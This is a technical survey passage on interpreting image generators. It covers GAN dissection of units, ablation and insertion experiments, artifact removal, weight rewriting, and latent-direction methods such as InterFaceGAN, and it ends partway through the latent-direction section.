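# Interpreting image generators: from GAN units and latent directions to sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

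## GANs, diffusion models and what it means to interpret them

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a text prompt, into a picture. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, appeared in 2014 and produce an image in a single pass. Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove the noise over many passes. They displaced GANs as the leading image generators from about 2020, partly because they train more stably and so scale more easily to huge collections of captioned pictures.

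Interpreting a generator means working out how the numbers inside it relate to the things in its pictures. For example, a researcher might look for a part of the network that corresponds to trees, then alter that part and see what happens to the trees. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that there was extensive research of this sort on GANs but comparatively little on diffusion models that run without a prompt. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) claimed more broadly in *One-Step is Enough* that diffusion models had "remained underexplored" while other researchers analyzed vision and language models.

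In both kinds of model, training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every picture. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute to produce a particular picture, so they change with the input. Schaerf (2025) draws this distinction at the outset of *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, the activations form a stack of grids called feature maps, each holding the response of one channel at every position. "Unit" here means one channel together with its feature map.

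### The GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers, z, and outputs an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs one number, the probability that the image came from the training data and not from G. Both networks train on the same quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

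E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is the average over real images x, and it is high when D gives them high scores. The second is the average over random z, and it is high when D gives generated images low scores. Training alternates between the two networks. Because D is differentiable, its gradient shows which changes to a generated image would raise its score, and backpropagation turns this into changes to G's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to police. They proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which G reproduces the distribution of the training data and D outputs ½ everywhere. Training is less stable in practice, and G can map many values of z to the same image if it gets too far ahead of D.

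After training, a GAN needs only its generator to make pictures, and each picture takes one forward pass, which makes the generator convenient to study. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split the generator at a chosen layer into r = h(z) and x = f(r), where z is the latent vector, r is the whole stack of feature maps at that layer, and x is the finished image. In the GANs they studied, z enters only at the start, so the layers after the split depend only on r. A researcher can overwrite part of r, run f on the result and compare the new picture with the original.

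StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, feeds its input in differently. The vector z, with 512 entries, first goes through a mapping network of eight layers, which outputs another 512-entry vector, w. The network that draws the image does not start from z or w at all. It starts from a learned constant, the same for every picture, and builds up from a 4 × 4 grid to 1024 × 1024 pixels over 18 layers. At each layer a learned linear transformation turns w into a "style", which consists of two numbers per feature map: a scale s and a shift b. The layer first normalises each feature map m to zero mean and unit variance, then applies the style:

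m′ = s · (m − mean(m)) / std(m) + b

In this formula, a style multiplies the entire feature map by the same number, so it suits properties of the whole picture, such as pose or lighting. Because the next layer normalises again, each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it. Karras and colleagues demonstrated this by copying styles from one generated face to another. Styles at the coarsest resolutions (4 to 8 pixels across) carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those at 16 to 32 pixels carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Styles at higher resolutions mostly changed the colour scheme and fine texture. StyleGAN also adds separate random noise at every layer, which determines details such as where individual hairs fall.

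The intermediate vector w is useful because the entries of z have to follow a fixed random distribution. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, no value of z should produce one, so the relation between z and the visible attributes has to bend to exclude that combination. No fixed distribution constrains w, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending. Karras and colleagues expected training to encourage this, since a straighter representation should make realistic images easier to generate. StyleGAN's design also complicates experiments, because the later layers receive w and fresh noise as well as the feature maps below them, so r alone no longer determines the image.

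### The diffusion model

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with a way of spoiling pictures. Take a clean training image x₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The index t runs from 1 to T, and Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000. The coefficient ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so x₁ looks almost clean and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. For each training example, the procedure picks an image, a random t and a random ε, computes xₜ, and gives xₜ and t to the network. The network predicts ε, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ε.

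Generation runs the other way. It starts from random noise x_T and applies the network again and again, each time removing part of the predicted noise ε̂:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (1 − αₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · n

Here αₜ is the factor for a single step (ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors up to t), and n is a little fresh noise, which the last step leaves out. One such pass is called a denoising step. DDIM, a deterministic variant, leaves out the fresh noise at every step, so x_T alone determines the result when there is no prompt. At any point, solving the noising equation for x₀ gives the network's current estimate of the finished picture.

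A diffusion model uses the same weights at every step. A unit therefore produces one feature map per step, or a thousand per picture, while a GAN's unit produces only one. The unit may not do the same job early on, when the input is nearly all noise, as it does near the end.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net as the denoiser. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) had designed this architecture in *U-Net* to outline cells in microscope images. The first half of the network repeatedly halves the resolution while adding channels, down to a narrow middle layer, and the second half builds the resolution back up. At each level, skip connections copy feature maps from the first half to the second, so fine spatial detail need not pass through the middle layer. This made the cell outlines sharper, but it also makes it harder to find where a diffusion model represents its image, because information can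 bypass the layer where one would most naturally look. Haas and colleagues studied h-space, which is researchers' name for the middle-layer activations over all denoising steps. They note that these activations determine most of the high-level content without completely specifying the image.

Running a large network a thousand times on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an image autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that restores it. The diffusion model then works entirely on compressed pictures, and the decoder turns the final one into pixels. In a common setup, a 256 × 256 colour image becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. Researchers call this grid a "latent", which is easy to confuse with z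 and w in a GAN. The grid is much closer to a shrunken picture, and it has a spatial layout that z lacks.

Rombach and colleagues also gave the U-Net a general way to take in a prompt, called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At certain layers, each position in the image produces a query vector Q, and each word produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

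softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position thus receives a weighted mixture of the words' values, with the most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. Given the prompt "a church with a tree", positions on the left of the picture might draw mainly on "tree" and those in the centre on "church".

Many models strengthen the prompt's influence further with classifier-free guidance. At each step, they run the network once with the prompt and once without, which produces two sets of activations, and then exaggerate the difference between the two noise predictions.

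*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) showed that diffusion models can replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT, built like the networks behind language models. A DiT cuts the compressed picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. With patches two positions wide, a 32 × 32 grid gives 256 tokens. A stack of identical blocks (28 in the largest model) then updates all the tokens, and in each block every token can use information from every other. The best version used the step number and the class of object to set scales and shifts that apply equally to every token, much like StyleGAN's styles. All the blocks have the same width, so a DiT has no narrow middle, and its activations are vectors at tokens rather than the feature maps of convolutional channels.

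Methods tied to the U-Net's shape therefore do not automatically transfer to transformers. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models, and the survey *Generative Models* (2026) counts them among the dominant designs. One widely used variant, MMDiT, keeps separate weights for image and text tokens but replaces one-way cross-attention with joint attention, in which the two sets of tokens attend to each other.

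### Distilled models

Samplers have improved since 2020, but ordinary diffusion models still need many steps. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives 50 as typical for the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model. Distillation uses a finished model to train a faster "student". *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) described the method behind SDXL Turbo, which makes an image in one to four steps. Several interpretability experiments rely on SDXL Turbo.

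The method uses three networks. The student starts with the weights of a trained diffusion model. It receives a noised image and outputs a clean one in a single pass. A discriminator, as in a GAN, scores that output against real photographs. The teacher, a second diffusion model with frozen weights, receives the student's output with new noise added and denoises it. The student's loss includes the distance between its output and the teacher's.

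Sauer and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on a smaller model, using FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). The student scored 20.6 with losses from both the discriminator and the teacher, and 20.8 with the discriminator alone. It failed with the teacher alone, scoring 315.6. A student that started from random weights also failed, at 293.6. They call both losses essential, though on these figures the teacher adds little beyond slightly better agreement with the prompt. So a model like SDXL Turbo has a diffusion model's architecture and starting weights, but its final training is largely that of a GAN. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists later versions of the idea from other developers, for still images and for one-step video.

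One-step mode is attractive for interpretability because it removes the time dimension, so a single pass turns noise into an image, as in a GAN. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo in this mode. These small networks reconstruct activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Such results need a separate check before anyone extends them to models that take many steps.

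### Three questions about a tree

Suppose a generator produces an image of a church with a tree beside it, and a researcher wants to know how some layer represents the tree. "Representing the tree" could mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The usual way to test whether activations contain information about a tree is to collect them from many pictures and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a tree is present. In a GAN of the older design, a probe is almost certain to succeed if it is powerful enough. Bau and colleagues point out that the activations r contain everything needed to produce the image, so they must contain the information that there is a tree in it; a powerful enough classifier could carry out the rest of the computation and inspect the picture. The interesting result is therefore how simple a probe can be and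 still succeed. Success is less certain in a diffusion model, because early in the process later noise may still determine whether a tree appears, and a single U-Net layer lacks whatever information the skip connections carry past it. When the model is given a prompt, a probe may also be detecting the word "tree" in the text rather than anything about the picture.

Information about a tree can be readable even when it is spread across hundreds of units, each of which also responds to other things. The tree has its own component if, for example, one unit's feature map is high over the tree and low elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found such a unit in a GAN that generates images of churches, and it located trees that looked quite different from one another.

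A match between a unit and a kind of object is only a correlation. A unit that seems to match trees might actually respond to grass, which often lies under trees in photographs of churches, or later layers might give its output hardly any weight. To test whether the unit helps produce trees, researchers have to intervene by changing its activation during generation, then look at the image. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and insertion forces it to a high value. When Bau and colleagues ablated a set of tree units, the trees around the churches vanished but the buildings stayed. The intact buildings matter because crude enough damage to any layer will remove a tree along with everything else. Insertion at other places in the picture made new trees appear.

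To run the same experiment on a diffusion model, the researcher also has to choose which denoising steps to intervene at and, under classifier-free guidance, which of the two passes to intervene in. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the same vector in both passes produced effects that worked against each other, as expected, since guidance amplifies only the difference between the passes. They instead added the vector in the pass with the prompt and subtracted it in the pass without the prompt.

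## Single units in GANs and the objects they draw

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units that draw particular kinds of object. They first compared each unit's feature map with the objects in the finished picture (dissection), then used ablation and insertion to test whether groups of units cause those objects to appear (intervention).

They applied the method to Progressive GANs, which came shortly before StyleGAN and consist of an ordinary stack of convolutional layers. Each generator had trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. The photographs had no object labels to indicate which pixels showed a tree or a table. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that these generators use 15 convolutional layers to turn 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 image.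 Many of the experiments concern the fourth layer, where each of the 512 units has a feature map of only 8 × 8 positions.

### Matching units to objects

An 8 × 8 feature map is too coarse to compare with a picture directly, so the first step enlarges it to the picture's full size. The second step applies a threshold. Every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold counts as "on", and the "on" pixels form a mask. Meanwhile, a separate segmentation network labels every pixel of the generated picture with the object it shows, which gives another mask containing only the tree pixels. The agreement between the two masks is their intersection over union, or IoU:

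IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, trees cover 500, and the two areas overlap on 300. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 300/600 = 0.5. The IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. Bau and colleagues average the overlap and the combined area over many pictures before dividing, so a unit scores lower if it is also active in pictures without trees.

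The threshold determines how much of the picture the unit's mask covers, from most of it at a low threshold to almost none at a high one. For each unit and object class, they chose the threshold that maximises I/H on a separate set of pictures. I is the mutual information between the two masks (how much knowing one mask reduces uncertainty about the other), and H is their joint entropy (the total uncertainty in the pair).

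The segmentation network recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as separate classes, to catch units that specialise in parts. They then gave each unit the label with the highest IoU, and counted the unit as a match if that IoU exceeded 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of pixels.

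One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. A unit in the living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 units in the third layer of the dining-room generator matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 units in the fourth layer of the living-room generator matched sofas. Other units matched smaller things, such as the legs of kitchen stools, and the conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

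These matches were concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost none, apart from two units that tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and parts of objects, while units from layer 10 onwards matched edges, colours and materials. Bau and colleagues later found that object units in VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs by type of scene, were most common in the last convolutional layer. This difference makes sense because a classifier's final output is a label for the whole scene, while a generator's is pixels.

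Better generators also had more units that matched a concept. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images raised the number of concept types with matching units by more than 40%. Also normalising the activations at each pixel raised the number of matching units by 19%. The number of matching units also grew as a bedroom generator was trained.

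### How much a match shows

An IoU of 0.05 is a low threshold. In the example above, with 400 active pixels and 500 tree pixels, an overlap of 43 pixels is enough to reach it. When a class is common, a mask can reach it by chance. If a class covers 10% of the picture and a mask covers a random 10%, the two will overlap on about 1% of pixels and together cover 19%. That gives an IoU of 0.053, and the masks agree on 82% of pixels, so the pair passes both tests. A score of 0.34 is well above this chance level, but the total number of "interpretable" units depends partly on the threshold.

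It also depends on the threshold. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues marked the top 1% of each unit's activations and required an IoU of 0.04. In the fifth layer of a kitchen generator, this gave 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. A mask that covers 1% of the pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.1 with a class that covers 10%, so this rule favours classes that cover small areas. Counts from the two papers are not directly comparable.

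Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human ones for the fourth layer of the living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine people looked at the patches where the unit was most active and described them in a word or two. At least half of the descriptions used the same word for only 201 of the 512 units. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of those 201 units, and 104 of these labels matched the human word. Most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa", and a second group of raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels.

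The automatic labels are mostly reliable where people see a clear concept, but people did not agree on a concept for 311 units, or 61% of the layer. Some of these units may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. The human labels also have a weakness, because each person saw only the 20 pictures that activated a unit most. One unit looked like a sofa unit in those pictures, but across a sample of 1,000 pictures it mostly matched ceilings.

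The segmentation network can only find concepts on its list, so the method had no confident label for a unit that reliably responded to white bars at the top and bottom of pictures. The network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU on its own test photographs was only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. It makes more mistakes on distorted pictures. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older, less realistic GAN that generated bedrooms, the labels included "sky", "ground" and "building" until the team excluded the units associated with the least realistic pictures.

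### Forcing units off and on

In the intervention stage, Bau and colleagues test groups of units, because an object usually depends on more than one unit. To insert an object, they set each unit in the group to its average activation at places where that object appears. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on diffusion models, using sparse features instead of units.

The segmentation network then measures how much of the object appears in each version of the picture. The average causal effect is the difference between the two, divided by the amount that normally appears:

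effect = (average area after insertion − average area after ablation) / normal average area

For example, if trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, insertion raises this to 30%, and ablation lowers it to 5%, then the effect is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 1.25. Ablation contributes 0.75 and insertion 0.5. Dividing by the normal area makes common and rare objects comparable. Without this division, doors would score near zero only because they cover so little of a typical picture.

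The remaining problem is to choose the group. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to test one by one. Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no choice with a continuous mask, α, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. Partial ablation multiplies a unit's activation r by (1 − α), and partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r, where k is the insertion value. A unit with α = 0.3 thus keeps 70% of its activation under ablation. Gradient descent can now adjust all 512 numbers together to minimise

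−effect(α) + λ‖α‖

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises a large mask, which pushes α down for units that contribute little. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with each unit's α proportional to its IoU for the class in the dissection results, scaled so that the best-matching unit has an α of 1.

Most locations in an image don't help identify the units that draw a rare object. The sky, for example, is useless for finding door units. Bau and colleagues therefore chose half of the sampled locations from places that already contained the object, and the other half from places where it would appear if all 512 units were set to their insertion values. After the search, they kept only the 20 units with the highest α for each class, so that every group was the same size.

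Ablating the groups of units found by this search removed more trees from church pictures than ablating the groups with the highest IoU, which suggests that the best-matching units do not always matter most. The IoU ranking still has some causal value, because when Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, the tree area fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute.

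In the kitchen generator, a simple threshold on one unit's peak activation predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so calling it "the window unit" would be misleading, even though its activity is clearly correlated with windows.

### Units that cause artifacts

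Intervention can also remove errors. GANs of this period often produced artifacts such as smears, impossible structures and patches of meaningless texture. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in the fourth layer and in about ten minutes found 20 units whose pictures contained obvious artifacts. They then ablated all 20.

Ablating these units lowered FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 43.16 to 27.14 on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated them. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges considered the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random ablation. This is one of the most convincing results in the paper because the random control rules out the possibility that any small ablation would help. However, the gain applies to pictures that were already likely to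 contain artifacts, not to the generator's average output.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give different figures for this experiment in *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same work. There, FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, and judges prefer the repaired picture 79.0% of the time. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the relative drop in FID is similar, at 39% compared with 37%.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 in which it was most active and calculated their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were also among the 20 that people had picked by eye. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested this automatic method on three Progressive GANs and found that it did not always help. One of the units it selected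 in the church generator was associated with natural pictures.

Their alternative starts with 2,000 generated pictures, which they labelled by hand as normal or defective. A classifier trained on these labels maps the defective regions in each picture, and the method scores each unit by how well its feature map overlaps these regions. It then turns down the highest-scoring 20% of units in several successive layers. The table gives the FID of 1,000 defective pictures from each generator, with normal pictures for comparison.

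| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Correction over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing which units to ablate by FID improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse. Tousi and colleagues did better on all three, but human raters still considered only about half of their corrected images normal. The correction also sometimes removed a person's glasses along with the defect. Tousi and colleagues found that each kind of artifact involved several units and that some units didn't represent a single clear concept. Ablating more units removed more of the defect but also damaged the trees and buildings around it.

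Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, used no labels. They observed that activations linked to artifacts tend to be high only in a small region around a particular latent code, while an activation linked to a normal mouth stays high over a large region. They used a score based on this difference to identify defective pictures in both Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. Ablating the units with the highest scores made pictures more realistic in most of the generators, but less so in the Progressive GANs for churches and bedrooms. Jeong and colleagues concluded that severe artifacts may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation.

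### Chairs that stay and doors that never appear

Some objects are much easier to remove than others. In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains or windows by ablating 20 units. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The type of scene also mattered, since windows were hard to remove from bedrooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that this reflects how much the training images varied. Practically every conference room has chairs, so the generator may be unable to draw the room without them, whereas curtains are optional. This is plausible, but they did not test it against a simpler explanation, that ablating 20 units may not be enough to remove the chairs. If a conference-room generator devotes as many units to chairs as the living-room generator devotes to sofas, ablating 20 would leave most of the chair units active.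 Ablating larger groups, and checking whether the rest of the room stayed intact, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Insertion showed that the same units can have different effects in different places. Bau and colleagues turned on 20 door units at one position of the 8 × 8 grid in the church generator. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, orientation and style suited the wall, and a door was especially likely to appear where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations produced no door.

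Bau and colleagues measured how much inserting the door changed the activations in every later layer, to see where the door was lost. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12, and it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers thus combine the door signal with information about the surroundings and suppress it where a door would be out of place. This measurement locates the suppression only roughly, and Bau and colleagues say their method could not answer how it works.

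### Comparing a generator with a classifier

The 2020 paper paired the generator experiments with similar ones on the VGG-16 scene classifier. For each type of scene, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, where 50% is chance, but accuracy over all 365 types of scene barely changed. Keeping only those 20 units left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%.

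A classifier unit that matches trees responds to a tree already in the photograph, whereas a generator unit that matches trees is active before there is any picture and helps draw the tree. Ablating units in a generator can therefore show what the network would have drawn instead.

When Bau and colleagues removed trees in front of a church, the walls and windows behind them appeared. They take this as strong evidence that the generator had computed a structured scene, including details that the finished picture hides. But the later layers may have filled the gap with a plausible wall only after the tree signal disappeared, much as they fitted new doors to their surroundings. The altered picture is consistent with both explanations. One test would be to look for information about the hidden windows in the activations before ablation.

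### Objects a GAN leaves out

Dissection can only find units for things that a generator draws. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for what was missing by running the segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and comparing how many pixels each class of object covered in each set. The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences.

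They also summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each class in generated and training pictures. The matrices Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those counts vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for the earlier WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two random samples of real bedroom pictures was 5.57, so sampling variation alone doesn't explain StyleGAN's distance.

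Low pixel counts for people could mean that the generator omits them, or that it draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest picture to each that the generator could produce. Searching over z worked poorly for a network this deep because the search got stuck far from the best answer, so they searched over the activations r of an intermediate layer and ran only the later layers.

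This easier search is still informative because the later layers alone can produce every picture the full generator can, and possibly more. If no value of r produces the person in the photograph, then no value of z can either. The search starts with a guess from a second network, trained to run the generator backwards, and then makes small adjustments at each early layer to bring the result closer to the photograph. When the target was a generated picture, the method recovered it almost perfectly, so large failures on real photographs probably reflect the limits of the generator rather than those of the search.

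In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing, and the scene continued as if nobody had been there. The generator left out difficult objects and kept the rest of the picture realistic, which helps to explain how a GAN can produce convincing samples while ignoring part of its training data. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), still describes the finding this way. Bau and colleagues left the reason for the omissions open, but rarity alone does not explain them, since people were more common in the church photographs than some objects the generator did draw, such as fountains.

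### Changing the weights

Ablation and insertion change a network's activations but not its weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of one layer so that every future picture would follow a new rule, such as drawing spires instead of domes.

They treated the layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The key k is the list of activations that arrives at one position, and it tends to be similar wherever the context is similar, for example at the tops of towers. The value v is the small patch of activations that the layer outputs in response. For a purely linear layer with weight matrix W₀, this means v ≈ W₀k for all the stored pairs. The aim is to make one key, k\*, produce a new value, v\*, and to disturb the other pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is

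W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises all the keys, which form the columns of K, and the vector Λ sets the size of the change. Multiplying the new weights by any key k shows what the edit does:

W₁k = W₀k + Λ · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)

The last bracket is a number that measures how closely k resembles k\*, after discounting what keys generally have in common. If it is close to zero, the output hardly changes. Λ is chosen so that the output for k\* becomes v\*. The change is rank-one, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Real layers are not linear, so Bau and colleagues fixed the direction C⁻¹k\* and found Λ by gradient descent.

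A user specifies an edit by copying an object from one generated picture, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places where the same change should apply. In a StyleGAN2 church generator, an edit that used ten directions rather than one to turn domes into spires converted 92.03% of dome pixels over 10,000 pictures and changed very little else. Retraining all the weights on the same examples converted only 41.16% and altered the rest of the picture much more. Replacing domes with trees was harder and converted 48.65% of dome pixels.

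The same approach could change relationships between distant objects. In a Progressive GAN for kitchens, adding a window to a wall makes reflections appear on shiny tables. A rank-one change to a single layer reversed this, so that new windows made the reflections dimmer. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* showed that a narrow edit can change a rule about light as well as the shape of an object. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later applied the method to image classifiers, for example to make one treat wooden wheels like ordinary wheels.

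Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting with ablating units. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes reproduced watermarks from its training photographs. Of 1,000 generated pictures, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Ablating the 30 units that correlated most with the text removed all of it from the middle but left it at the bottom of six pictures. Ablating 60 units left it in four and began to distort the churches. Rewriting the model with a rank-one edit removed every visible watermark and changed little else.

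Bau and colleagues chose the units by correlation instead of searching for the largest causal effect, so the comparison does not test rewriting against the strongest form of dissection. The edit also depended on ablation, because its target was a picture from which the 30-unit ablation had successfully removed the text. Even so, the edit worked better than the ablation. It acts along one direction that combines all the units feeding into the layer, and for watermarks this gave more precise control than switching off whole units.

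## Directions in GAN latent spaces

Instead of changing units inside a generator, a researcher can leave the network as it is and change only the latent code that goes into it. The edit is a single addition:

z′ = z + a·n

Here n is a vector with as many entries as z, and a sets the strength of the edit. If adding the same n makes many faces look older, then n is a latent direction for age, and a negative value of a makes the faces look younger. Directions can capture properties that dissection misses. Age and pose affect a whole face, so a segmentation network has no patch of pixels to label as "age" or "pose".

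### Arithmetic with faces

The first well-known examples came from Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their model, DCGAN, was an early convolutional GAN that turned 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 picture, and they trained one version on about 350,000 faces. They borrowed a test from research on word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) spells out one of the versions with faces:

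man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses = woman with glasses

Arithmetic on latent codes gave unstable results when each term was the code of a single face, but consistent results when each term was the average of three codes. This is probably because a code also determines pose, hair and lighting, so the difference between two faces' codes includes differences in those attributes. Averaging cancels some of them. The same arithmetic on pixels produced only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

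Radford and colleagues also averaged the codes of faces looking left and of faces looking right, and took the difference as a "turn" vector. Adding fractions of this vector to other random codes, which is the edit z + a·n, turned the faces generated from them. They showed a small number of pictures, but did not report a success rate or measure what else changed. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic for smiles and hair on a Progressive GAN, again judging the results by eye.

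The simplest directions to try are the individual entries of z. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2020) varied each of the 100 entries in turn for a GAN that generates small greyscale images of clothing, and used a classifier to measure how the image changed. Only a few entries had a large effect on any given class, such as sandals. An optimisation method that adjusted all the entries together selected mostly the same entries, with an average overlap of 0.75.

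However, the axes of z are not special. The distribution of z is usually chosen to be the same in every direction, which makes single entries equivalent to random directions, as Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace*. Ranking the entries against one another doesn't show that they work better than random directions. Most researchers therefore searched for directions at any angle.

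### Finding a direction with labels

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, the best-known supervised method, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They worked mainly with a Progressive GAN that generates celebrity faces from a 512-entry z, and looked for five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.

They first generated 500,000 faces and kept the latent code of each. A separate classifier, trained on labelled photographs, scored every face on each attribute. For age, for example, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then trained a linear support vector machine on only the latent codes of 70% of these faces. A linear support vector machine separates two groups with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, and leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The latent direction n is the vector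 of length 1 perpendicular to the hyperplane.

The method assumes that an attribute's score grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane:

score(z) = λ · nᵀz

The product nᵀz is that distance, positive on one side and negative on the other, and λ is a constant. Since nᵀn = 1, moving from z to z + a·n raises the score by λa for any starting face.

Shen and colleagues tested the hyperplanes on the remaining 30% of the clear cases and on the 480,000 faces that they had not selected:

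| | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The second row is the harder test because it includes middle-aged faces and half-smiles. The classifier that supplied the labels is also less reliable on such faces, so it may have caused some of the errors.

Shen and colleagues edited faces to test whether moving along n also changes the attribute. All five directions worked in the examples they show. The pose direction turned heads gradually, although its training labels distinguished only left from right. It also produced faces in profile, which were scarce in the training photographs.

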